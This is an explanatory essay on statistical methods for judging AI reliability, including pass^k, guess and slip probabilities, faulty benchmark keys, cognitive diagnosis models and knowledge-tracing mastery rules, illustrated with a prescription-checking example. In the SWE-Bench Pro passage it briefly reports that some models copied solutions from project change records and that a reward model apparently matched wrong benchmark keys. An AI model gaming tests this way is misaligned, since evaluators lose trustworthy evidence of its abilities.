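One way to avoid this problem is conservative Bayesian inference. The tester states only what the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is no more than one in 10,000. Many complete sets of prior beliefs fit that statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method uses the set that leads to the least confidence in the system.

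Suppose a tester starts out 80% confident that a system's failure rate is no more than one in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is no more than one in 1,000. The most pessimistic beliefs that fit this starting point put 80% on a rate of exactly one in 10,000 and 20% on a rate just above one in 1,000. The odds start at 4 to 1 in the system's favour, and each correct answer multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. They reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 1,730 correct answers, compared with 3,000 under the zero-failure bound. A tester who starts with 90% confidence needs only about 830. One who starts with 50% needs about 3,270, which is more than the bound requires, so a prior that weak doesn't shorten the test.

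The 80% needs a basis. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that draws on similar earlier systems, and on a system's record before an update if there is reason to think the update improved it. It also describes staged deployment, in which a company starts with limited use and expands it as a safe record raises the conservative estimate. Utah's plan to reduce physician checks in steps follows similar logic but does not include the calculation.

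This reply is only partly convincing for AI systems. Some versions of the method rely on confidence that a program contains no faults, which is conceivable for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant but not for a language model, which is known to make mistakes. Earlier versions of a program are evidence about a new one only if they resemble it in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software engineers had no convincing measure of similarity. There is no obvious measure for language models either. The method is still useful for modest claims, such as an error rate of one in 1,000, where the test is feasible anyway and good prior evidence could halve its length. Strigini (2025) told a workshop that stating such arguments formally can show that a claim is outlandish and that a similar, usually more modest claim could be proved.

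### Succeeding every time

A success rate averaged over many tasks doesn't show whether a system would succeed again at the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can check each attempt and keep one that works, but a shop whose AI agent handles refunds needs pass^k, because every customer with the same request should get the right result.

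To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. If an agent succeeds in 6 runs out of 8, both runs are successes in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%.

In the τ-bench tasks, an agent acts as a customer service worker and a second language model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was only about 25%.

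That drop is large, but smaller than it would be if all tasks were equally hard for the model. With a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of them. If it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, pass^8 would have stayed at 61%. GPT-4o was between these extremes. It could almost always do some tasks, but on many others the result varied from run to run.

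Agents have become much more capable since then, but measurements from 2026 still show large gaps between completing a task once and completing it every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5 that operates a computer through its screen. It succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, and all ten times on about 36%.

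The researchers also looked for the cause of the inconsistency. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so they switched this randomness off for three smaller models. Two became more consistent and one became less so, and all three still failed some tasks they had solved before. Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%.

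Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They scored consistency separately from success, so an agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent on it. Consistency remained low for all the models. The researchers' broader measure of reliability improved only slightly in two years, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

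Newer models have the same problem. In the Terminal-Bench results that Sediqin and colleagues analysed, Claude Fable 5.1 officially passed 43 of 66 tasks, but failed 21 of those 43 at least once in five runs. Opus 5.5 officially passed 47 and failed 13 of them at least once. Agents can also be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each task. In one category, 11 of the agents never got all three attempts right on any task, and repeating the tasks did not help.

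These tests use too few repeats to certify an agent on individual tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five on a task could still have a success rate of 55% on it, the same bound that applies to any run of five. Such counts were unstable when Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 five times on the same tasks in two separate rounds. In one round, its scores varied on 25% of 87 tasks. In the other, which used 50 of those tasks, its scores varied on 46%.

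## Guesses and slips: how much one answer counts

A lower bound on a system's success rate gives every correct answer the same weight. But a correct answer to a yes-or-no question is weaker evidence of skill than one to a question with a thousand possible answers, because a system without the skill would get the yes-or-no question right far more often. The guess and slip probabilities measure this difference and determine how much one answer should change a tester's opinion.

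### The weight of one answer

A system with the skill answers correctly unless it slips, so its chance of a correct answer is 1 − slip. A system without the skill answers correctly with the guess probability. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a correct answer. The same reasoning applies to a wrong answer, which has probability slip with the skill and 1 − guess without it:

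odds after a correct answer = old odds × (1 − slip) / guess

odds after a wrong answer = old odds × slip / (1 − guess)

Suppose the doctor starts with even odds that the system has the skill, puts the slip probability at 0.1, and will stop checking once the probability of mastery reaches 0.95. A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so the answers have to multiply the starting odds by at least 19. If the guess probability is 0.2, each correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and two in a row are enough. If the guess probability is 0.5, the factor is 1.8, and the doctor needs six correct answers because five fall just short. At 0.8, the factor is 1.125, and the doctor needs 25.

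| Guess probability | A correct answer multiplies the odds by | Correct answers in a row to reach 0.95 | A wrong answer divides the odds by | Correct answers that one error cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 2 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 6 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.125 | 25 | 2 | 5.9 |

The last column shows how many correct answers one error cancels, calculated as the logarithm of the factor for an error divided by the logarithm of the factor for a correct answer, ignoring the sign. When guessing is easy, an error moves the odds less, but it cancels more correct answers because each of them raises the odds only slightly. With one error in the record, the doctor needs 4, 8 or 31 correct answers instead of 2, 6 or 25. These numbers are the same wherever the error occurs, provided the system isn't learning as it goes. Bayesian knowledge tracing adds a parameter for systems and students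 that do learn.

The guess probability mostly determines how much a correct answer raises the odds that the system has the skill, and the slip probability mostly determines how much an error lowers them. If the doctor lowers the slip probability from 0.1 to 0.01 and keeps the guess probability at 0.2, a correct answer multiplies the odds by 4.95 instead of 4.5, but an error divides them by 80 instead of 8. If the two probabilities add up to 1, systems with and without the skill are right equally often, so no number of answers can distinguish them.

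### What counts as a guess

A student who picks at random from four options is right a quarter of the time, but a language model's guess probability is often higher. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that multiple-choice questions from popular benchmarks can often be answered from the options alone. A tester can roughly estimate the minimum guess probability by hiding the question and counting how often the model still picks the right option.

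A model without the skill can still get an open question right, even with no options to choose from. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of the correct answers from three small models. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human graders checked the working behind 117 correct answers to competition mathematics problems and judged it sound in only 58. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound working.

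These percentages give the share of correct answers that came without sound reasoning, whereas the guess probability is how often a model answers correctly when it lacks the skill. The competition results allow a rough estimate of the guess probability. The models attempted 146 problems and solved 58 of them soundly. They also gave the right answer to 59 of the other 88, so if the skill was missing on all 88, the guess probability was about 0.67. With a slip probability of 0.1, the doctor would need about ten correct answers in a row on such problems to reach 0.95. The true guess probability is probably somewhat lower than 0.67, since a model may leave out a step that it could have supplied.

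Some correct answers probably come from memory. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems by making them answer with no working. The right answer was among the 64 most probable candidates for 33 to 73% of the problems, depending on the dataset. Some problems may be easy, but the paper concludes that memorisation contributed significantly.

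### What counts as a slip

People slip when they are tired or careless. A language model may slip because it picks words partly at random. It may also give the right answer in the wrong form, such as a sentence instead of the required single letter, and a marking program may then mark it wrong.

Other slips come entirely from the test. In SWE-bench, models repair real software, and automatic checks are then run on the repairs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some of the original checks were so specific that they could reject correct repairs, and others could fail because of the operating system or programming language version.

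Testers need to distinguish slips caused by randomness in the system from errors in the marking. If randomness makes a prescription system approve a dangerous renewal, the patient is harmed whether or not the system has the skill to judge renewals correctly, and the doctor should expect such errors to continue in use. A marking error harms nobody once the test is over, and the doctor should remove it before judging the system.

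Human markers make errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for their effect:

observed accuracy = true accuracy × chance of accepting a right answer + (1 − true accuracy) × chance of accepting a wrong answer

Suppose physicians accept 97% of correct renewal decisions and 30% of wrong ones. A perfect system would then score 97%, below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion in its first stage. A system that scored 96% would be right 98.5% of the time. To correct scores in this way, the state would have to measure the physicians' error rates, for example by giving them cases with agreed answers.

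### Faulty answer keys

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, contain many faulty items. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored highly. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every item that any model got wrong. About 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was faulty. One problem had ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

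Such items make errors much less informative. If a system's true slip probability is 0.01 and 5% of the keys are wrong, the system will appear to slip about 6% of the time. With a guess probability of 0.2, an error should then divide the odds of mastery by about 13 instead of 80.

Faulty answer keys don't explain every remaining error. After Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty items, no model they tested in early 2025 got everything right on most of the benchmarks. Many models misread a sentence in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and it gets full of ink. They decided that "it" meant the pen rather than the coffee. Developers had stopped using several of these benchmarks because they assumed the last few errors were noise, so they missed real failures on easy questions.

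Faulty questions can also change how systems rank. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the corrections and second from the top afterwards. When all the systems score nearly perfectly, a few wrong answer keys can affect the ranking more than real differences between the systems do.

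On harder tests, the faults are more common and more difficult to settle. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could confirm only 668 of them as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the items with a revised question or answer, and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only test. Models helped to find the suspicious items and propose repairs, so the new key may lean towards answers that models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, and such a bias is unlikely to account for a rise of 38 points.

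Items that strong models fail are a good place to look for wrong keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a 28-question high-school statistics exam. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used 114 models' answers to nearly 21,000 items to check whether stronger models matched each item's key more or less often. If stronger models match a key less often, it is probably wrong. Of the 200 items that scored worst on this measure, 95% were mislabelled, although Land and Bikel relied on GPT-5.4 to weigh the evidence about each label.

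These methods work less well if the models share misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of several hundred models on two public leaderboards were substantially correlated, and more so among the more accurate models. If a dozen strong models reject an item's key, they may therefore all be making the same mistake. They may also all accept a wrong key, and Vendrow and colleagues would have missed any such item.

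Faulty answer keys can even raise the guess probability. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. Skill doesn't help a model reproduce a mistake in the key, so this one had probably seen the benchmark's data or been tuned too closely to it.

Something similar may have happened on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test of software repair. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the audit that followed. If 30% of the tasks were broken and a model passed 80% of all the tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some faults may have been harmless,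 but the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Items that need several skills

So far each item has tested one skill. Many real tasks need several, and a wrong answer doesn't show which one was missing. Educational testers handle this with the DINA ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") model. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) traces it to papers by Haertel in 1984 and by Junker and Sijtsma in 2001.

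The tester first draws up a table, known as the Q-matrix, that lists which skills each item needs. A test taker who has every skill on the list for an item passes it unless they slip. Anyone who lacks even one of those skills passes only by guessing. In symbols, η is 1 if the test taker has all the required skills and 0 otherwise, and:

chance of a correct answer = (1 − slip)^η × guess^(1 − η)

This small example from prescribing uses a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2. The last three columns give the chance of a correct answer.

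| Item | Skills needed | System with both skills | System with dose skill only | System with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a weekly dose to a daily one | Doses | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Spot a clash between two drugs | Interactions | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Lower a dose because of a second drug | Doses and interactions | 90% | 20% | 20% |

Suppose the doctor starts with even odds on each skill separately. If the system fails the first item, the probability that it has the dose skill falls from 50% to 11%. If it fails the third item instead, that probability falls only to 36%, because a missing interaction skill could explain the failure equally well. A test meant to show which skill is missing therefore needs some items that use only one skill.

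The model gives no credit for having only some of the skills an item needs, and *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) calls it too rigid for subjects where skills interact in complicated ways. In a generalised version, which *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) applies to a physics test, each skill can raise the chance of success by its own amount, and combinations of skills can add further amounts. This version fits more situations but has more quantities to estimate.

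### DINA applied to language models

The largest application to AI is by Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*. They used public results for language models on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. They removed the models and problems with less than 5% correct answers, which left 2,765 models and 903 problems.

These problems had no Q-matrix, so Liu and colleagues built one. They used a language model to group problems with similar wording and solutions into 28 clusters, and treated each cluster as a skill. They then used the 2,765 models' answers to revise the Q-matrix. For example, they had first grouped one problem under complex numbers, probably because r³ = 1 appears in its solution. The answers indicated that it belonged under solving equations, which is the skill the problem requires.

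The average guess probability was 0.15, and the average slip probability was about one half. Liu and colleagues report the slip probability as 0.53, but if that figure follows the definition in their formula, the slip probability is 0.47. On these averages, a correct answer multiplies the odds of mastery by three or more, while an error divides them by less than two. Failing one of these problems is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skills.

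With a slip probability of one half, a model that counts as having "mastered" every skill a problem needs still gets it wrong about half the time, which is too often for a doctor to trust it with prescriptions. Slip values tended to be higher on problems that fewer models solved, with a correlation of −0.88 between the slip value and the share of models that solved the problem. This suggests that the slip values reflect difficulty that the 28 skills leave out.

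Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated answers, where they knew the true skills. With 30 skills, 1,000 items, 3,000 models, and guess and slip probabilities of 0.3, it identified 98% of individual skills correctly but got a model's complete list of skills right only 61% of the time. The simulated answers fit the DINA model exactly and had fewer slips than the real ones, so the real diagnoses are probably less accurate. The diagnoses are most useful for finding large differences within a family of models. For example, DeepSeek models averaged 0.58 on common divisors and multiples and 0.20 on vectors.

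*From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study in finance, tested 30 models on 70 concepts from China's accountancy exam, with three expert-written questions per concept. Its statistical method takes the idea of a Q-matrix from DINA but places skills on a continuous scale, and the paper reports no guess or slip values. It counted a concept as mastered if its estimated probability exceeded 0.9. GLM-4 answered 63% of the questions correctly and mastered 40 concepts, while a version of Doubao answered 84% correctly but mastered only 34.

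This reversal is possible if GLM-4's errors were concentrated in a few concepts and Doubao's were spread over many. But three questions per concept are too few to be sure. If the odds of mastery start even, the chance of a correct guess among four options is 0.25 and the chance of a slip is 0.1, then three correct answers give a 98% probability of mastery, while two correct and one wrong give 63%. A single slip can therefore decide whether a model gets credit for a concept.

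The study's settings made slips more likely. Kuang and colleagues had the models choose words with more randomness than usual and cut off each answer after 64 tokens, or a few dozen words, which left little room to work through a problem. They averaged ten answers to each question, which reduces the effect of the randomness but can't correct a poor question or give the models space to calculate.

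### When the two probabilities vary

The doctor's calculation used one guess probability and one slip probability throughout. Similarly, the standard form of Bayesian knowledge tracing gives each skill a single pair of these values for all learners and items, as *Learning meets Assessment* (Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues, 2018) explains. Later versions let the values differ.

Guess probabilities can differ greatly between items. Suppose the program that approves every request now refuses 1% of them at random, and that 80% of requests deserve approval. It is right about 79% of the time, so the doctor might use a guess probability of 0.8 and wait for 25 correct answers. But the program's guess probability is 0.99 on requests that deserve approval and 0.01 on the others. With a slip probability of 0.1, a correct approval slightly lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.91. A single correct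 refusal multiplies them by 90, which is enough to pass the doctor's threshold. This is why tests such as *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), a physics test for students, estimate guess and slip probabilities separately for every item.

Estimating the guess and slip rates separately requires data from many test takers, and even then the answers may not be enough. A 70% pass rate on an item could mean that all the systems have the skill and slip 30% of the time, or that 60% have it and never slip while the others guess correctly a quarter of the time. To choose between these explanations, the tester has to compare answers across items or use outside evidence, such as a check of the answer key.

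Unskilled systems also differ in how often they guess correctly. Suppose the doctor doesn't know whether a system without the skill would guess correctly 20% or 80% of the time, and considers both equally likely. The doctor then needs 20 correct answers before trusting the system, not the six that the average rate of 50% would suggest. As the run of correct answers gets longer, the 20% guesser becomes an implausible explanation, and the doctor is left comparing a skilled system with an unskilled one that guesses well.

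Several answers can also be right for the same lucky reason. Suppose a skilled system gets each item of a certain type right 90% of the time. An unskilled system has a 20% chance of having learned a shortcut that works on every such item, and without the shortcut it gets them all wrong. The first correct answer multiplies the odds that the system is skilled by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2). After that, an unskilled system must have the shortcut and will get every later item right, so each further correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.9. Ten correct answers in a row therefore multiply the odds by just 1.7, whereas treating the answers as independent would give a factor of 3.4 million.

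Real cases are rarely so extreme. Still, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had seven models judge 250 items repeatedly and found a strong correlation between a model's judgements of the same item in every setting.

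## Bayesian knowledge tracing and the rules for declaring mastery

An odds calculation based only on guess and slip probabilities assumes that the test taker either had the skill before the first item or will never learn it. Teachers can't assume this, because students learn from the exercises that also test them. A pupil who gets three fraction problems wrong and the next five right has probably learned something, so the early errors should no longer count for much.

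After each answer, Bayesian knowledge tracing adds a step to the odds calculation that slightly raises the probability of mastery, in case the student has just learned the skill. This makes sense for students, but for an AI system that doesn't learn from the test, the same step can halve the number of correct answers a tester requires, without any evidence to justify the reduction.

### Four parameters and two steps

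The model that Corbett and Anderson built into their Lisp tutor has four parameters for each skill:

- the starting probability, which is the chance that the student already has the skill before the first exercise, perhaps from reading the textbook
- the learning probability, which is the chance that a student who lacks the skill acquires it at each opportunity to use it
- the guess probability
- the slip probability

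The tutor updates its estimate in two steps after each answer. The first step is Bayes' rule. If p is the probability of mastery before the answer, then:

after a correct answer: p′ = p × (1 − slip) / [p × (1 − slip) + (1 − p) × guess]

after a wrong answer: p′ = p × slip / [p × slip + (1 − p) × (1 − guess)]

This is the same rule as multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, written in probabilities. The second step allows for learning:

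new p = p′ + (1 − p′) × learning probability

Suppose the starting probability is 0.36, the learning probability 0.1, the guess probability 0.3 and the slip probability 0.05. If the student's first answer is correct, Bayes' rule raises the estimate from 0.36 to 0.64, and the learning step raises it to 0.68. If the answer is wrong, Bayes' rule cuts the estimate to 0.04, and the learning step raises it to 0.13. The tutor sets more exercises until the estimate reaches 0.95. The model assumes that students never forget a skill they have learned, so it has no step that lowers the estimate to account for forgetting.

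Corbett and Anderson tested the model in 1992 on 25 college students, using parameters they had estimated from an earlier group. Each student did 40 required exercises and then between 1 and 49 extra ones set by the tutor. Across 203 steps in the required exercises, the model's predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the students' actual accuracy.

Each of the tutor's 35 rules had its own parameters, but these were the same for every student. Corbett and Anderson suspected that the tutor would therefore overestimate what slower students had learned and stop their practice too soon. When they split the class by quiz score and estimated the parameters again, the better half had a starting probability about 30% higher and a learning probability about 10% higher. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) showed that Bayesian knowledge tracing can treat groups of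 students inequitably when it makes wrong assumptions about how they learn. A tester who judges one AI system using parameters estimated from another also risks misjudging what it has learned.

### When the test taker does not learn

A language model's skills are mostly stored in its weights, the numbers its developer sets by training. If the weights are frozen and each request starts a fresh conversation, the system is no better at its tenth renewal than at its first. Its learning probability is then zero, so Bayesian knowledge tracing reduces to the plain odds calculation. A tester who keeps a learning probability meant for students credits the system with learning that cannot have happened.

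Take the doctor who starts with even odds, assumes a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.8, and stops checking at 0.95. Without learning, that takes 25 correct answers in a row. With a learning probability of 0.1, the two steps combine into:

new odds = (old odds × likelihood ratio + 0.1) / 0.9

The likelihood ratio of a correct answer is 1.125, so each one now multiplies the odds by 1.25 and then adds about 0.11. After 12 correct answers, the odds are 20.6 to 1, which is above the threshold. The correct odds for a frozen system with the same record are 4.1 to 1, a probability of 80%. The doctor has therefore accepted a 1 in 5 chance of false certification instead of the intended 1 in 20.

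| Guess probability | Correct answers needed with no learning | Correct answers needed with a learning probability of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 12 |

The learning step largely determines the estimate when answers are weak evidence, and hardly matters when each answer is strong evidence. If the guess probability were 0.9, skilled and unskilled systems would be right equally often, so the answers would carry no information. The estimate would still pass 0.95 after 22 items, whether the answers were right or wrong. Learning probabilities in real tutors can be much higher than 0.1, and averaged about 0.5 in both halves of Corbett and Anderson's class. At that rate, the estimate would pass 0.95 after four uninformative items.

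The learning step also limits how far errors can lower the estimate. Each error pulls it down and each learning step pushes it up, and van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, worked out where the two balance:

lowest estimate after many errors = (1 − guess) × learning probability / (1 − guess − slip)

With the doctor's numbers, this is 20%, so a system could get 100 renewals wrong in a row and still have a 20% chance of mastery according to the model. Fifteen correct answers would then take it past 0.95. That may be fair to a student who has finally understood, but a sensible doctor wouldn't trust a frozen system with that record. Van de Sande also found that the model stops making sense if the learning probability is above a certain limit. With the doctor's numbers, the limit is 0.5, and above it even a wrong answer raises the estimate.

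Because the model allows for learning, an early error counts less against the system than a late one. If the system gets the first request wrong, the doctor needs 13 correct answers in total. If the error comes after 11 correct answers, the doctor needs 15 in total. For a frozen system, the doctor needs 31 in both cases.

### AI systems that learn and forget

Some AI systems do improve while people use them. If a doctor corrects a decision during a conversation, the correction becomes part of the model's input and can improve its later answers in that conversation. The improvement normally ends when the conversation does. A product can keep the benefit longer by saving notes about corrections and feeding them back to the model, although a note about one drug may not help with another. Developers can also train a model further on cases doctors have reviewed. The model's skill then changes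 from one version to the next, whereas the learning step assumes it changes a little after every answer.

All these kinds of learning depend on feedback. In the standard model, students learn by attempting an exercise and finding out how they did. A test that only records an AI system's answers gives it no feedback, so the tester should set the learning probability to zero. Knowledge tracing can suit machines that do learn from a tutor.

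Assuming that nobody forgets is risky when a developer replaces the model. Suppose the doctor's system has 100 correct answers in a row, which makes the odds of mastery about 130,000 to 1 without any learning step. The developer then releases a version that lacks the skill but still gets 80% of requests right by guessing. If the doctor keeps adding answers to the old record, the estimated probability of mastery will take about 200 requests on average to fall below 0.95, and the new version will get about 40 of them wrong.

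Later versions of the model add a forgetting probability, the chance that a student who has the skill loses it before the next item. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give the learning step in this form:

new p = p′ × (1 − forgetting probability) + (1 − p′) × learning probability

For an AI system, it makes more sense to apply forgetting at each update than after every answer. Suppose the doctor is 99% sure that the old version had the skill and thinks there is a 20% chance that the update removed it. The estimate falls to 79%, and the new version must give 14 correct answers in a row to bring it back to 95%. The 20% is a judgement about the developer's updates and can't be estimated from the old version's answers.

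### Three in a row

Many platforms use simpler rules than Bayesian knowledge tracing. ASSISTments, a free homework platform, has exercises that students finish by answering a set number of questions correctly in a row, often three. Doroudi found the version of Bayesian knowledge tracing for which each rule is the best possible policy, which showed that these rules make implicit assumptions about guessing, slipping and learning.

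A student who gives two correct answers and then makes an error has to start again, so the rule treats this student the same as one who has not yet answered anything correctly. That is right only if the error proves that the student lacked the skill when answering, which by Bayes' rule requires a slip probability of zero.

With a slip probability of zero, a guess probability of 0.2, and starting and learning probabilities of 0.1 each, Bayesian knowledge tracing reproduces the rule of three exactly. After one correct answer the probability of mastery is 42%, after two it is 81%, and after three it is 96%, which passes the usual threshold. An error at any point sends the estimate to zero, and the learning step then raises it to 10%, where it started.

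If slips are rare, the in-a-row rule can work nearly as well as the full model. Doroudi cites simulations by Pelánek and Řihák in which students learned exactly as Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes, and the rule still often did almost as well, provided it required the best number of correct answers. When slips are frequent, the rule discards too much evidence. After one error, a student with nineteen correct answers has to start again from zero, just like a student who has got everything wrong.

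For a frozen AI system, the rule's assumptions contradict each other. If the system never slips, its first error shows that it lacks the skill. If it also can't learn, no later streak should change that conclusion. Letting it start a new streak after an error makes sense only if it might have learned something since.

Restarting the count after each error gives an unskilled system more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the doctor keeps checking until the system gets ten answers right in a row. A skilled system with a slip probability of 0.1 will take about 19 requests on average, and an unskilled one with a guess probability of 0.8 will take about 42. Both will eventually pass, so the rule mainly delays the unskilled system. To avoid this, the doctor would have to count every error since the test began or limit the number of requests.

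### Points rules

ALEKS, a tutoring system used mainly for mathematics, has a more forgiving rule. Apart from a few details, students gain a point for each correct answer, lose one for each error, and finish a topic at five points, or three in some cases. The score never falls below zero. An earlier version gave two points for a correct answer and took off one for an error.

Doroudi calls such rules tug-of-war heuristics and shows that they need no assumption about how or when students learn. They detect a jump in the success rate from the guess probability to one minus the slip probability. Quality engineers face the same problem when they watch a production line for a change in the share of faulty parts. A standard tool for this is the CUSUM chart, which adds the logarithm of each new observation's likelihood ratio to a running score. The score resets to zero whenever it would become negative,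 and the chart signals a change when the score passes a set limit.

The points in the rule therefore correspond to likelihood ratios. Adding one point for a correct answer and subtracting one for an error is right if an error lowers the odds of mastery by the same factor that a correct answer raises them, as happens when the guess and slip probabilities are equal, such as 0.2 each. Under the older ALEKS rule, a correct answer counted for twice as much as an error, which suits skills that students rarely guess but often slip on. A guess probability of 0.1 and a slip probability of 0.35 would fit that rule closely.

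The doctor's case is at the other extreme, with a guess probability of 0.8 and a slip probability of 0.1. One error cancels about six correct answers, so the rule should add one point for a correct answer and subtract six for an error. Under ALEKS's present rule, a skilled system would reach five points after about 6 requests on average and an unskilled one after about 8, so the rule would hardly distinguish them.

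A points rule can't give the probability that a student has the skill, because that would require an assumption about how students learn. Doroudi explains that the designer can instead control how long an unskilled student will usually practise before the rule passes them by mistake, for example by setting the limit so that 95% of unskilled students get at least a chosen number of exercises first. This is useful in a tutor, where eventually passing an unskilled student does little harm. A frozen AI system that lacks the skill will also pass eventually, and the jump in skill that the rule is meant to detect can't occur during its test.

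The same method could be more useful after certification. A developer may replace the model at any time, so a clinic could reverse the chart to look for a fall in the success rate. A good record from last year would have little effect on the running score, which stays near zero while the system does well, so a new run of errors would soon push it up.

### How much the choice of model matters

Pelánek and Řihák (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of Mastery Learning Criteria*, compared several criteria on simulated and real data for a single well-defined skill. They found that the choice of model mattered less than what information the criterion used and where the designer set the threshold.

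*Analysis and design of mastery learning criteria* (Pelánek and Řihák, 2018), a longer version of this work, recommends a simple moving average that gives recent answers more weight. Each new average combines the old average, which has a fixed weight, with the latest answer, which has the remaining weight. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Suppose the old average has a weight of 0.9, the average starts at zero and the threshold is 0.95. A student who makes no mistakes then reaches the threshold after 29 answers. If the next answer is wrong, the average drops to 0.86, and ten more correct answers bring it back above the threshold. Unlike the in-a-row rule, the average keeps most of the credit for past work after a mistake.

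The drawback is that 0.95 has no clear meaning here. Pelánek argues in *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria* that most mastery thresholds mix how much of the skill the student has with how sure the tester is about that. An estimate of 0.8 could describe a student who almost certainly knows most of a topic, or one who may know all of it but has answered only two questions.

If a skill is all or nothing, a Bayesian knowledge tracing estimate of 0.95 can only mean that the student has very probably learned it, not that the student has learned most of it. Pelánek considers the all-or-nothing assumption plausible for a very narrow skill, such as adding fractions with the same denominator. But designers often apply the model to broad topics, where students can know part of the material.

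To separate the two quantities, Pelánek divides skill into several levels, each with its own chance of a correct answer. Students can move up one level at a time. The model keeps a probability for every level, and the designer chooses which level counts as mastery and how probable it must be that the student has reached it. In one example, a student gets five of the first ten questions right, then makes one more error and answers the next eight correctly. The probability that the student has reached the required level is 1% after five answers, 26% after ten and 97% after nineteen. If the designer requires a probability of 95%, the student passes at the nineteenth answer.

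Pelánek then simulated students who learned in this gradual way and fitted ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing to their answers. Students at the top level rarely made mistakes, but the fitted slip probability was 0.31 with 15 answers per student and 0.07 with 50, even though the simulated learning process was the same. With the usual 0.95 threshold, the model nearly always declared mastery too early.

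These were simulations, and Pelánek's model had the advantage of being built on the true process. Pelánek does not expect it to change many decisions in real systems and offers it mainly as a way to think about thresholds. But the experiment shows that forcing a graded skill into two states can produce a high slip probability. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found an average slip probability of about one half when they fitted the DINA model to language models' answers to hard mathematics problems.

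When a doctor checks an AI system's prescriptions, assuming a slip probability of 0.1 defines mastery as being right 90% of the time. If the guess probability is 0.2, two correct answers are enough to be 95% sure of that kind of mastery. Being 95% sure that the system is right 99% of the time takes 299 correct answers without an error. Utah's pass marks for Legion set a required success rate, but not how certain the state must be that Legion meets it. Pelánek suggests that reporting the average score and the number of attempts separately may sometimes be enough, and a clinic could easily do that.

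### Can data reveal the parameters?

All these calculations need values for the guess, slip and learning probabilities. Designers of tutoring software usually estimate them from students' answers, but researchers have disagreed about whether the answers contain enough information.

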